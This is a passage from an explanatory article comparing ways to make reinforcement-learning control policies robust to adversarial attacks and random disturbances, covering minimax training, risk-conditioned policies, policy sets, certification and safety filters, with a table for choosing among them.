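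But a policy that takes half an hour to train must still be tested before use, and the full test would take almost 22 hours on 64 processor cores. The quick check with 40 attackers would take about 25 minutes on 40 cores, but it might miss the strongest attack. When Andam and colleagues tried between 7 and 56 randomly chosen attacker settings, they never found a stronger attack than their full search had. An engineer who expects to retrain often could train and fully test policies for several budgets in advance, then retrain only when a new condition falls outside all of them.

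### What each option can promise

A minimax policy addresses a specified attack most directly, because its training objective includes the attack and the budget, but it can still fail. In tests by Andam and colleagues, a WocaR-RL policy trained for ε = 0.05 on Walker2d collapsed at that budget. A risk-conditioned policy offers no guarantee against such an attack, so the engineer has to test it.

In ordinary conditions, the library has an advantage because it can include a policy with no protection. A risk-conditioned policy at α = 1 should match that policy, but the one in the driving study did not. A single minimax policy can't be relaxed, so its operator accepts lower performance in exchange for protection on every run.

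Neither approach reliably handles conditions it wasn't trained for. Minimax policies can lose their protection quickly when an attack exceeds the training budget, as Advis did on Walker2d. A low α gives no assurance about events the simulator never produced. A set of policies with a bandit can adapt to an attack nobody predicted, but only if one of the policies works against it and the operator can tolerate the failures along the way.

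Certification is easiest for a single fixed policy. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds random noise to what the policy observes and then proves a lower bound on its average return. The bound holds for any attack whose total size over the run stays within a given budget, and it can be computed for a range of budgets. On the games Pong and Cartpole, the guaranteed return was higher than what an unprotected policy earned under attack. Certification alone therefore doesn't require a separate policy for each budget.

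An operator could in principle apply the same procedure to a risk-conditioned policy, with one certificate for each permitted α. But each certificate would bound only the average return, not the CVaR that α is supposed to control.

A computer can efficiently calculate the worst-case average return of one fixed policy in a small model with known limits on its probabilities, as long as the uncertainty in each state is independent of the uncertainty in the others. Engelen and colleagues prove that it is much harder to certify that a set of policies always contains a nearly optimal one. They expect that no efficient general method exists for this, even for sets of simple policies in problems where no state ever recurs. A buyer can therefore reasonably ask for the worst-case average return of each policy in a set, but not for proof that the set always contains a nearly optimal policy.

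### Which option to choose

| Situation | Best starting point |
|---|---|
| The attack and its limit are known and stay the same | One minimax policy |
| The attack is known, the limit differs between sites, and training takes hours | A minimax policy for each limit |
| Attacks are unpredictable, runs are frequent, and failures are cheap | A small set with selection during use |
| The danger is ordinary chance, and users differ in how much they mind a loss | A risk-conditioned policy |
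| Training is very expensive, and several degrees of caution are needed | A risk-conditioned policy restricted to a few tested levels |

Many real systems face both ordinary chance and a specific threat. A delivery drone, for example, faces random delays and gusts up to some maximum strength. Its designer could combine a risk-conditioned policy with a minimax safety filter. As *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) explains, a safety filter checks each action that a policy proposes and substitutes a safer one if the worst permitted disturbance could then carry the system out of the states from which it can stay safe. The filter works with any policy, so the operator could change α without retraining the filter.

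Someone still has to specify the largest disturbance in advance. For complex systems, the filter also relies on neural networks that only approximate the worst case, so it needs its own tests against attacks. A filter that intervenes often could distort the meaning of α, because the filter would choose many of the actions instead of the policy.

Another combination uses the screening results from the cost calculation, which already show how each risk level performs at each budget. The method of Engelen and colleagues uses the same information to select a small set. The engineer could keep the two or three levels that cover the most budgets and lock the rest. If every level fails at one budget, the engineer could train a single minimax policy for it. This would take two training runs instead of five, but the engineer would also have to test switching between the two networks mid-run.
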